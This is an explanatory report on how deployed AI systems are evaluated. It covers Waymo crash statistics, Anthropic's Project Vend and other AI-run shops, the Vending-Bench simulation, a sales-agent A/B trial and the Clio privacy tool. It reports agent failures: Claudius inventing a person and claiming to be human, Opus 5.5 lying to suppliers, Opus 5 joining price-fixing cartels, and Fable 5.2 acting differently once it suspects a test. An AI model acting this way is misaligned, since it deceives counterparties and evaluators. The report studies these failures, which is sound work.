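The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the city. Waymo estimates the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own overall rate of 0.67 would be 90% lower than the San Francisco figure and 66% lower than the Phoenix figure. The company therefore averages the human rates, weighting each city's rate by the miles Waymo drives there.

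Crash rates also vary within a city, and passengers mostly want to go to busy areas, where crashes are more common. Since October 2024, Waymo has divided each city into squares of about half a square mile and given more weight to the human crash rate in squares where its cars drive more. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), this raised the human crash rate used for comparison by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, using data up to July 2024.

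Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in Waymo's areas happened on freeways. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so leaving them out raises the human crash rate. If freeways carried 40% of the traffic, for example, the remaining roads would have 78% of the crashes and 60% of the traffic, so their crash rate would be 1.3 times the rate on all roads.

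The last big adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, because it has no suitable estimate of how many go unreported.

The next table shows roughly how the main result would change without these adjustments, assuming that adjusting for location still raises the human rate by 29%, as it did in 2024.

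| Human injury-crash rate | Per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|
| With both adjustments | 3.77 | −82% |
| Without the location adjustment | 2.92 | −77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | −74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | −66% |

Waymo therefore has an advantage even without the two adjustments, though they make it look larger. The correction for unreported crashes is the less certain of the two, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits vary between cities.

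Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo look worse. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's more serious crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, when crash rates are higher, the human crash rate is too low for a fair comparison.

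The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles to test whether older cars explained the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2026) summarises the results as 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for all human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with modern safety features. Older cars therefore explain very little of the gap. A similar comparison with careful drivers is much harder because nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive.

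### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, matched Waymo's crashes to police records in a different way. They asked which of the driverless cars' crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported.

Three researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They read the descriptions and excluded those that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that only 22% of these were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to report. At least two of the three had to agree on each case.

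Sixty-four of the remaining crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

The similar percentages come from very different crash rates. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49. Teoh and colleagues excluded many minor injuries, such as cases where someone complained of pain but left the scene, and didn't adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. These choices lowered the Waymo and human rates by a similar proportion.

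In San Francisco, the choice of area made a bigger difference. Teoh and colleagues averaged human injury crashes over the whole urban area, including places where Waymo's cars seldom drove, and got a rate of 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure for human drivers. They found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 90% fewer in Waymo's analysis, and only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. According to Waymo's release notes, Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which may partly explain the smaller gap for all crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven too little there for a reliable comparison.

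Waymo didn't conduct this analysis, but the analysis relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. A separate study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding didn't need mileage because it matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Abdel-Aty and Ding found crashes less likely with automation in most situations. But their data included cars driven by a person with computer assistance, so the result doesn't apply only to driverless cars.

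### The crashes that Waymo avoids

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The table shows Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026 and its estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
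| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those of human drivers. Other drivers seem to cause most of Waymo's rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

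A driverless car can contribute to a rear-end crash by braking suddenly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a simulated test in which a new version of the software braked earlier and harder for a pedestrian than the previous version. That could make the pedestrian safer but give the driver behind less time to react. A count of crashes regardless of fault includes both effects.

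Some of the reduction in injuries may also be due to empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, so empty cars can't explain most of its advantage.

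### How many miles it takes to study deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very dangerous car could drive millions of miles without one. If fatal events happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no deaths, researchers set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

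*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied to driverless cars the calculation behind the 3/n limit used earlier for harm from the Kenyan clinics' AI adviser. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

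Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. The relative standard error of a count of k deaths is about 1/√k, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive enough miles. Waymo covered the distance by running a taxi service. Its previous update, Waymo (2026), covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the latest one added about 50 million in three months.

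Waymo's total is almost exactly the required 275 million miles, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. A person in another car died, and the Waymo was not at fault. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

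The other crash happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The motorcyclist fell into the road, and another car hit him. Its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

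Waymo's rules put both crashes in the category of serious injury or death, because its cars were in traffic, another vehicle hit them and someone in the crash died. The company's percentages imply three crashes in that category, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, happened after the analysis ended and outside the five areas it covered. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a human-driven car had struck the man first.

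The 1.09 figure is not a fair comparison for these crashes because it counts deaths, while Waymo counts each of its cars involved in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. In Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

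Two is fewer than six, but chance could still explain it. If the true average were six, the probability of two or fewer would be:

e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 0.06

If news reports had missed one fatal crash before July 2026, the probability would rise to about 15%. The calculation is rough because the human figures end in 2024 and don't include Atlanta. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

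Waymo's cars did nothing obviously wrong in either crash, but many human drivers in fatal crashes are blameless too. A fair comparison that left out these two crashes would also have to leave out those drivers, and police records don't always make that possible.

### What the crash rate leaves out

A car can drive dangerously without hitting anything. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports that Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries and then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year. These events did not affect the 82% figure, and even a serious crash there would not have changed it, because the comparison excludes freeways.

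US drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, because children may be crossing. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for such a bus and sent a remote worker the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The mistake came partly from the remote worker, and Waymo's crash rate measures the whole service, including its remote staff.

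Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, after installing a correction by 17 November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the correction, though Waymo reported no collisions. Later that month, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the new recalls had no fix yet.

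Waymo's cars can also cause harm by getting in the way. The Verge Today (2026) describes one that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, so delays like this rarely appear in the data.

The crash rate is also an average over many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, but this could hide a bad new version. Suppose an update doubled the injury-crash rate and Waymo's cars drove 10 million miles with it. That would add about 13 crashes to the existing 182, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. A regulator would learn almost nothing from the total about whether the latest version was safe.

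The reporting rules also changed during the count. Until June 2025, companies had to report any property damage. NHTSA then set a $1,000 threshold for many crashes without injuries, but companies still had to report any damage when the driverless car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. No data on human drivers match this rule, so Waymo stopped publishing its comparison for all property damage. The change didn't affect the injury and airbag figures.

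### Can reports to regulators measure safety?

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Hung-Yu Lin and colleagues argue that researchers often draw conclusions that data like these can't support. NHTSA collects crash reports to find faults in vehicles. Its database doesn't include the miles driven, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars. Some companies may also choose easier roads or have better sensors for detecting minor collisions. Lin and colleagues say that before researchers claim one system is safer than another, they should state what they are measuring, how much driving it covers, the driving conditions, and the comparison group.

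This is a strong objection to ranking companies by the number of crashes they report. It is weaker against the comparisons by Waymo and Teoh's team, which account for mileage, restrict both sides to similar roads and focus on outcomes that are hard to overlook. But two of the paper's concerns still apply. The results cover city streets in five areas with little snow, so they may not hold in a Boston winter. The mileage needed to calculate crash rates also comes from the company with the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues accept that companies often have to supply such data, but ask for open methods and independent replication where possible.

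The main argument for using these data is that laboratory tests can't replace them. Waymo's 2022 test had more than 13,000 scenarios, which engineers could repeat for every new version of the software. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests help find faults before anyone gets hurt. But engineers choose the situations and simulate the people around the car, so the tests don't measure how often those situations arise or what real drivers do when they are behind a driverless car.

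Researchers also know fairly little about how well simulated safety results match real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared what the sensors detected, 96 compared how the car moved, only 34 looked at safety outcomes such as collisions, and one compared how people behaved. A short driving test has a similar weakness. In testimony on driverless cars, RAND pointed out that such a test can show basic skill but can't measure a crash rate, because crashes are too rare.

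Laboratory tests are therefore better than crash records for judging whether a new version is ready for the road, but worse for judging whether the service has reduced injuries. Much of the collection of crash records is already automated, since the cars log their miles and their sensors record collisions. People still have to obtain police reports, remove duplicates and decide which crashes are comparable. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. A language model could probably do much of that reading, but it couldn't recover the details that companies had blacked out.

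It also couldn't supply missing mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month, location and type of operation. The reports they studied included 53 crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, and ten of these were at least possibly serious enough to involve the police. Without Zoox's mileage, they couldn't calculate whether its crash rate was better or worse than a human driver's.

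## AI agents that sell: one office shop and a hundred shopping sites

Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to measure its safety because crashes are rare, but a shop makes or loses money every day. Two very different deployments of AI agents measured success by sales. In one, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office and watched what happened. In the other, software divided 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites among an AI sales agent and several alternatives. The shop revealed failures nobody had planned to test for, but it couldn't show how well agents sell in general. The website study produced precise estimates, though some are hard to reconcile with each other.

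### How the office shop lost money

Anthropic reported on the first phase of *Project Vend* in June 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. A Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran it for about a month, choosing the products, setting the prices, deciding when to restock and answering customers on Slack. Anthropic's partner, the AI testing company Andon Labs, charged an hourly fee to fill the shelves. Even this shop was partly a simulation, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

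Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. A six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, costs $15 online. When a customer offered $100 for one, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free. For a while it asked customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The biggest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

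Staff also persuaded Claudius on Slack to give them discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to negotiate lower prices. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering codes, but it was offering them again within days.

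On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing a note about an imaginary meeting in which security staff had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

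### The second phase and its new problems

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described in December. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order, though a human still approved its purchases. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

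Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

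Anthropic made many changes during the study, some at overlapping times, so it is hard to say which helped most. Anthropic also mentions that employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts might have fallen somewhat even with the old model. Before-and-after studies usually have this weakness.

The remaining failures mostly involved people trying to trick the agents or test their limits. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius without any evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name.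 Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the system in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Although the shop had become profitable selling to friendly colleagues in an office, more determined customers could still bankrupt it.

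### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna a debit card and told it to build a profitable business. Luna chooses the products, sets prices and schedules the three employees, who open the shop and stock the shelves.

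The shop has lost a lot of money, but reports differ on how much. Entrepreneur reported a loss of $62,000 after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop had just over $60,000 of its original $100,000 left after five months, with about $20,000 in revenue and about $20,000 in fees for the AI model. On those figures, the account had paid out about $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI fees come to $57,500, which would leave only $2,500 for stock and three people's wages. Either Andon Labs paid some of the costs from other funds, or one of the reports confused the amount lost with the amount left.

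Luna has been as generous with employees as Claudius was with customers. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that someone first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself. Andon Labs has also stepped in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. Luna's prices are high, and etailment mentions a book that normally costs $25 being offered for $48.

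A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. In its first week it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

### The simulated shop

Andon Labs also has a benchmark for this kind of work, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock to the machine and sets prices, while a program calculates sales from the price, season, weather and day of the week. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and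 from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The last column compares each balance with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, as given in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
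| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

All of these models made a good profit, but even the best reached only about a quarter of the human estimate. The small gaps in the table mean little. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, but the margin of error on Astra's score alone is $1,074.

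The scores are weak evidence of whether the same models could run Andon Market. The simulated machine costs $2 a day to keep, while the boutique's rent is about $250 a day, so the best balance in the table would cover the rent for just over two months. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra also costs $810 in model fees, which aren't subtracted from the score. Luna's fees over five months were about 25 times that amount.

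Real customers also joked about tungsten cubes, invented election results and proposed illegal onion contracts, which simulated customers don't do. Most of the failures caused by persuasion appeared only when real people could talk to the agent, and the problems with time off and employment law appeared only with real employees. Andon Labs has used its real machines to improve the benchmark, which now includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but the designers could add those problems only after they knew about them. A long simulation might have produced something like Claudius's claim that it was a person, because that failure began with a conversation that never happened.

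In the simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run it told a new supplier that its old one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six games it played against other models. In the real shops, agents built on Claude mostly gave too much away. This may be partly because the shops used different models, and because models in the simulation are told that only their final bank balance counts.

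Models can also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as traps. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its low score. Still, a model may behave differently when it suspects its customers are fake than when it serves real people.

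### What a single shop can establish

Project Vend had no control group, and nobody repeated it under the same conditions, so it can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. The blue blazer episode showed that an agent of this kind can mistake itself for a person, and the second phase showed that an agent with suitable tools and human help can sell snacks at a profit for weeks.

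Benchmark results vary by luck even when the simulated conditions are the same. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5's average had a margin of $2,094 either way, so a single run could easily end $2,000 above or below the average. In a real shop, the results also depend on customers' unpredictable behavior. Anthropic's employees were unusual customers because many of them were deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. They probably found more faults in a month than ordinary customers would have, so the number they found is a poor guide to how an agent would do in an ordinary shop.

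Andon Labs had other AI agents running real shops besides Claudius. By August 2025 the company had seven machines, six models and more than 500 users, with over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). This is broader evidence than one shop provides, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the models unless the locations and customers were similar. To find out how much the newer model improved the shop, Anthropic would have had to run the old and new models side by side for months in several offices, with the same tools and someone to restock the fridge in each office.

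### How software ran an experiment on 100 websites

On a website, researchers can make that kind of comparison with an A/B test. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million real conversations between buyers and sellers. The trial ran from 1 May to 30 September 2026 on 60 online shops, 25 travel sites and 15 sites for services such as language schools and home repairs. Benjamin Tannenbaum, the only author, founded and runs the company that operates Javo. Many of the sites came through his network of clients and agencies, and he does not claim to have had independent statistical review, study registration or outside ethics approval.

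The software assigned visitors to groups using an identifier in each visitor's browser. It combined the identifier with a string of characters specific to the site and ran the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. On a site with three groups, for example, visitors whose number ended in 00 to 19 might get no agent, those from 20 to 59 might get Javo, and those from 60 to 99 might get OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A returning visitor with the same identifier stayed in the same group. Twenty sites that already had staff answering chats also had a fourth group, whose visitors could chat with a person.

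Javo and GPT-5.2 used the same chat window, greeting, product data and safety filters, and both disclosed that they were AI. The main difference was therefore the model, although GPT-5.2 also got sales instructions from a professional trainer.

The sites' order systems recorded purchases and linked them to the visitor's identifier. The main measure was revenue per visitor on the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, minus refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial. It included everyone assigned to a group, even the 92% who never opened the chat. Site owners need this figure because an agent can do well with the people who talk to it and still add little to total sales.

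| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| No agent | Share of visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Same share, among visitors who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Human staff | Same share, among visitors who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

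Comparing only the visitors who chatted is fair for Javo and GPT-5.2, because people decided to send a first message before either model had answered. The comparison with human staff is weaker, because 5.8% of visitors in the human group started a chat, compared with 8.1% in the Javo group, so the people who chatted may have differed. Tannenbaum concludes that Javo was not unacceptably worse than human staff and cost 6 cents per conversation instead of $3.40. The acceptable shortfall is 10% in the paper's plan and 7% in its results, but the interval is within both limits.

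### Figures that don't fit together

An increase of 10% over no agent is plausible. Tannenbaum cites an earlier field experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3%. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is harder to believe. If the sites earned 10.0% more with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% more than with GPT-5.2, then adding GPT-5.2 would have reduced their revenue by about 6% (1.100/1.169 = 0.94). Tannenbaum doesn't report how GPT-5.2 compared with no agent, though the trial had the data for it.

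The size of the revenue gap is also hard to explain. Visitors who never chatted had the same experience with either model, so the whole gap must come from those who did. If Javo sold to 21.6% more of the visitors who chatted and the average order was the same size, those visitors would have to account for 78% of revenue (16.9/21.6) to raise the total by 16.9%, but they were only 8% of visitors. In planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 8% of visitors who chatted would buy something, compared with 2.2% of all visitors, which would make them about 29% of buyers. He expected a revenue gap of 1% to 4%. Javo's customers may have placed much larger orders, but on his assumptions about who would buy, the orders would have had to be about 30% larger to produce a 16.9% gap.

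The group sizes also differ by more than chance would likely explain. Javo and GPT-5.2 were supposed to get equal shares of visitors, but Javo had 5.6 million and GPT-5.2 had 5.7 million. With 11.3 million visitors, chance would typically produce a gap of about √11,300,000, or 3,400, but the actual gap is about 100,000. Tannenbaum excluded some sessions at two sites because of a recording error, and the exclusions may have fallen unevenly. Even if all the missing Javo visitors would have bought nothing, leaving them out would have raised Javo's revenue per visitor by less than 2%. The imbalance can't explain Javo's advantage, but it suggests that something went wrong in the assignment or the records.

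### Whether the benchmark predicted sales

Before the trial, Tannenbaum tested the models on SalesLLM, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. Javo scored 7.01 out of 10, and the best general-purpose model scored 6.21. Javo also sold more to real customers, so the benchmark's ranking of the two was correct. But only two models were tested with real customers, and a random ranking would have been correct half the time.

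Adding the human sellers makes the benchmark look less reliable. On SalesLLM, people with one to three years' experience scored 6.13, about the same as the best general-purpose model and well below Javo. On the websites, human staff matched Javo, which had clearly outsold GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because the two groups of sellers were different people, and some of the website staff were more experienced. Tannenbaum also cites evidence that changing the simulated customer can reorder the ranking, with a correlation of only 0.24 between models' English scores under two different simulators.

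Choosing a model by its sales score could mean choosing one that follows shop policies less reliably. A version of Javo that wasn't trained on what it was allowed to promise had a sales score of 7.13, slightly higher than the version Tannenbaum used in the trial. But it passed 58% of tasks on a separate test of following shop policies, while the trial version passed 73%.

### Why software could do most of the work

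As in the A/B test of translation systems, software assigned the visitors and recorded their purchases, often within minutes. The visitors were already coming to the sites, so nobody had to recruit them, and nobody had to phone them afterwards. The agents talked to them without supervision. Refunds took longer, but the order systems recorded those too.

This makes very large samples easy to collect. About 2.2% of visitors were expected to buy something, which is close to the rate of treatment failure in the Kenyan clinic trial. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting an 8% relative increase from 2.2% takes about 116,000 people per group. The 100 websites sent that many visitors to the no-agent group in about a week, while the Kenyan researchers needed daily phone calls to follow fewer than 10,000 patients.

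People still did some of the work. Site owners had to agree to take part, the sales trainer spent up to 14 hours on GPT-5.2's instructions, and auditors read 5,000 conversations for false claims and improper pressure. A language model labelled how the agents sold, and people checked a sample of 600 conversations. According to these labels, Javo asked about customers' needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. Once this is in place, though, testing another model mostly means connecting it to the same chat window and waiting for visitors.

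### Customers who regret a purchase

Purchases are easy to count, but a sale that benefits the shop can still be bad for the customer. The trial checked for some signs of this. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent, and complaints and cancellations were also slightly less common with Javo. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's.

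Those rates are low, but Javo chatted with 452,000 visitors and sent about four messages in each conversation, so a rate of 0.15% comes to roughly 2,700 unsupported claims in five months. The trial didn't measure how many customers believed them or bought something because of them. Complaints and returns may not show this either, because customers who never learn that a claim was false have no reason to complain, and some may not bother to return a $30 candle they regret buying.

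The researchers also didn't ask customers whether they were glad they had bought something, or follow them long enough to see whether they came back. The results don't show whether the extra sales were new spending or purchases people would otherwise have made at another shop. Software could track repeat purchases in a longer trial, but the researchers would have to ask customers about regret, and many wouldn't reply.

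## Chatbots and agents in everyday use: safety evidence from their records

Companies that run chatbots have records of the conversations but not of whether the chatbot harmed anyone, whereas an online shop's order system records every purchase. There are far too many conversations for people to read, and many contain things users wouldn't want a stranger to see. AI companies therefore have language models read them, much as METR did with coding agents' records to estimate how much time the agents saved. The resulting estimates of how often conversations show signs of serious trouble are less certain than the huge samples suggest, and they can't show whether the chatbot caused the trouble.

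### How Clio summarises private conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, the system Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models. In one example, from a public collection of chats, someone asks how to make a father character in the game Minecraft. First, a small model briefly summarizes what the user wants, with instructions to leave out private information. Clio also records simpler facts, such as the language and the number of messages.

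Next, software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the summaries into groups based on these numbers. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description. The Minecraft question went into a group about developing video games. Finally, a model arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under a few dozen broad headings. Analysts see the groups and their descriptions but not the conversations.

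To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from output like Clio's, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then checks the description of each remaining group and removes the group if the description contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues found no private details left in the output of a run on 5,000 conversations, but they can't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy because the descriptions are free text.

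The minimum group size also hides rare events. If one person asked for help with a terrible crime, the conversation would probably not appear in the results. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one such search, it found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke its rules.

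Clio is very cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

### How Anthropic checked Clio's accuracy

Checking the system required people to read some conversations. Staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors involved long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some topics out. Staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that in about 3% of them, the conversation didn't clearly belong in its group.

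For a larger test, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. They think the drop is partly due to Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse. Claude models both wrote and sorted the conversations, so the test may have been easier than sorting what real people type.

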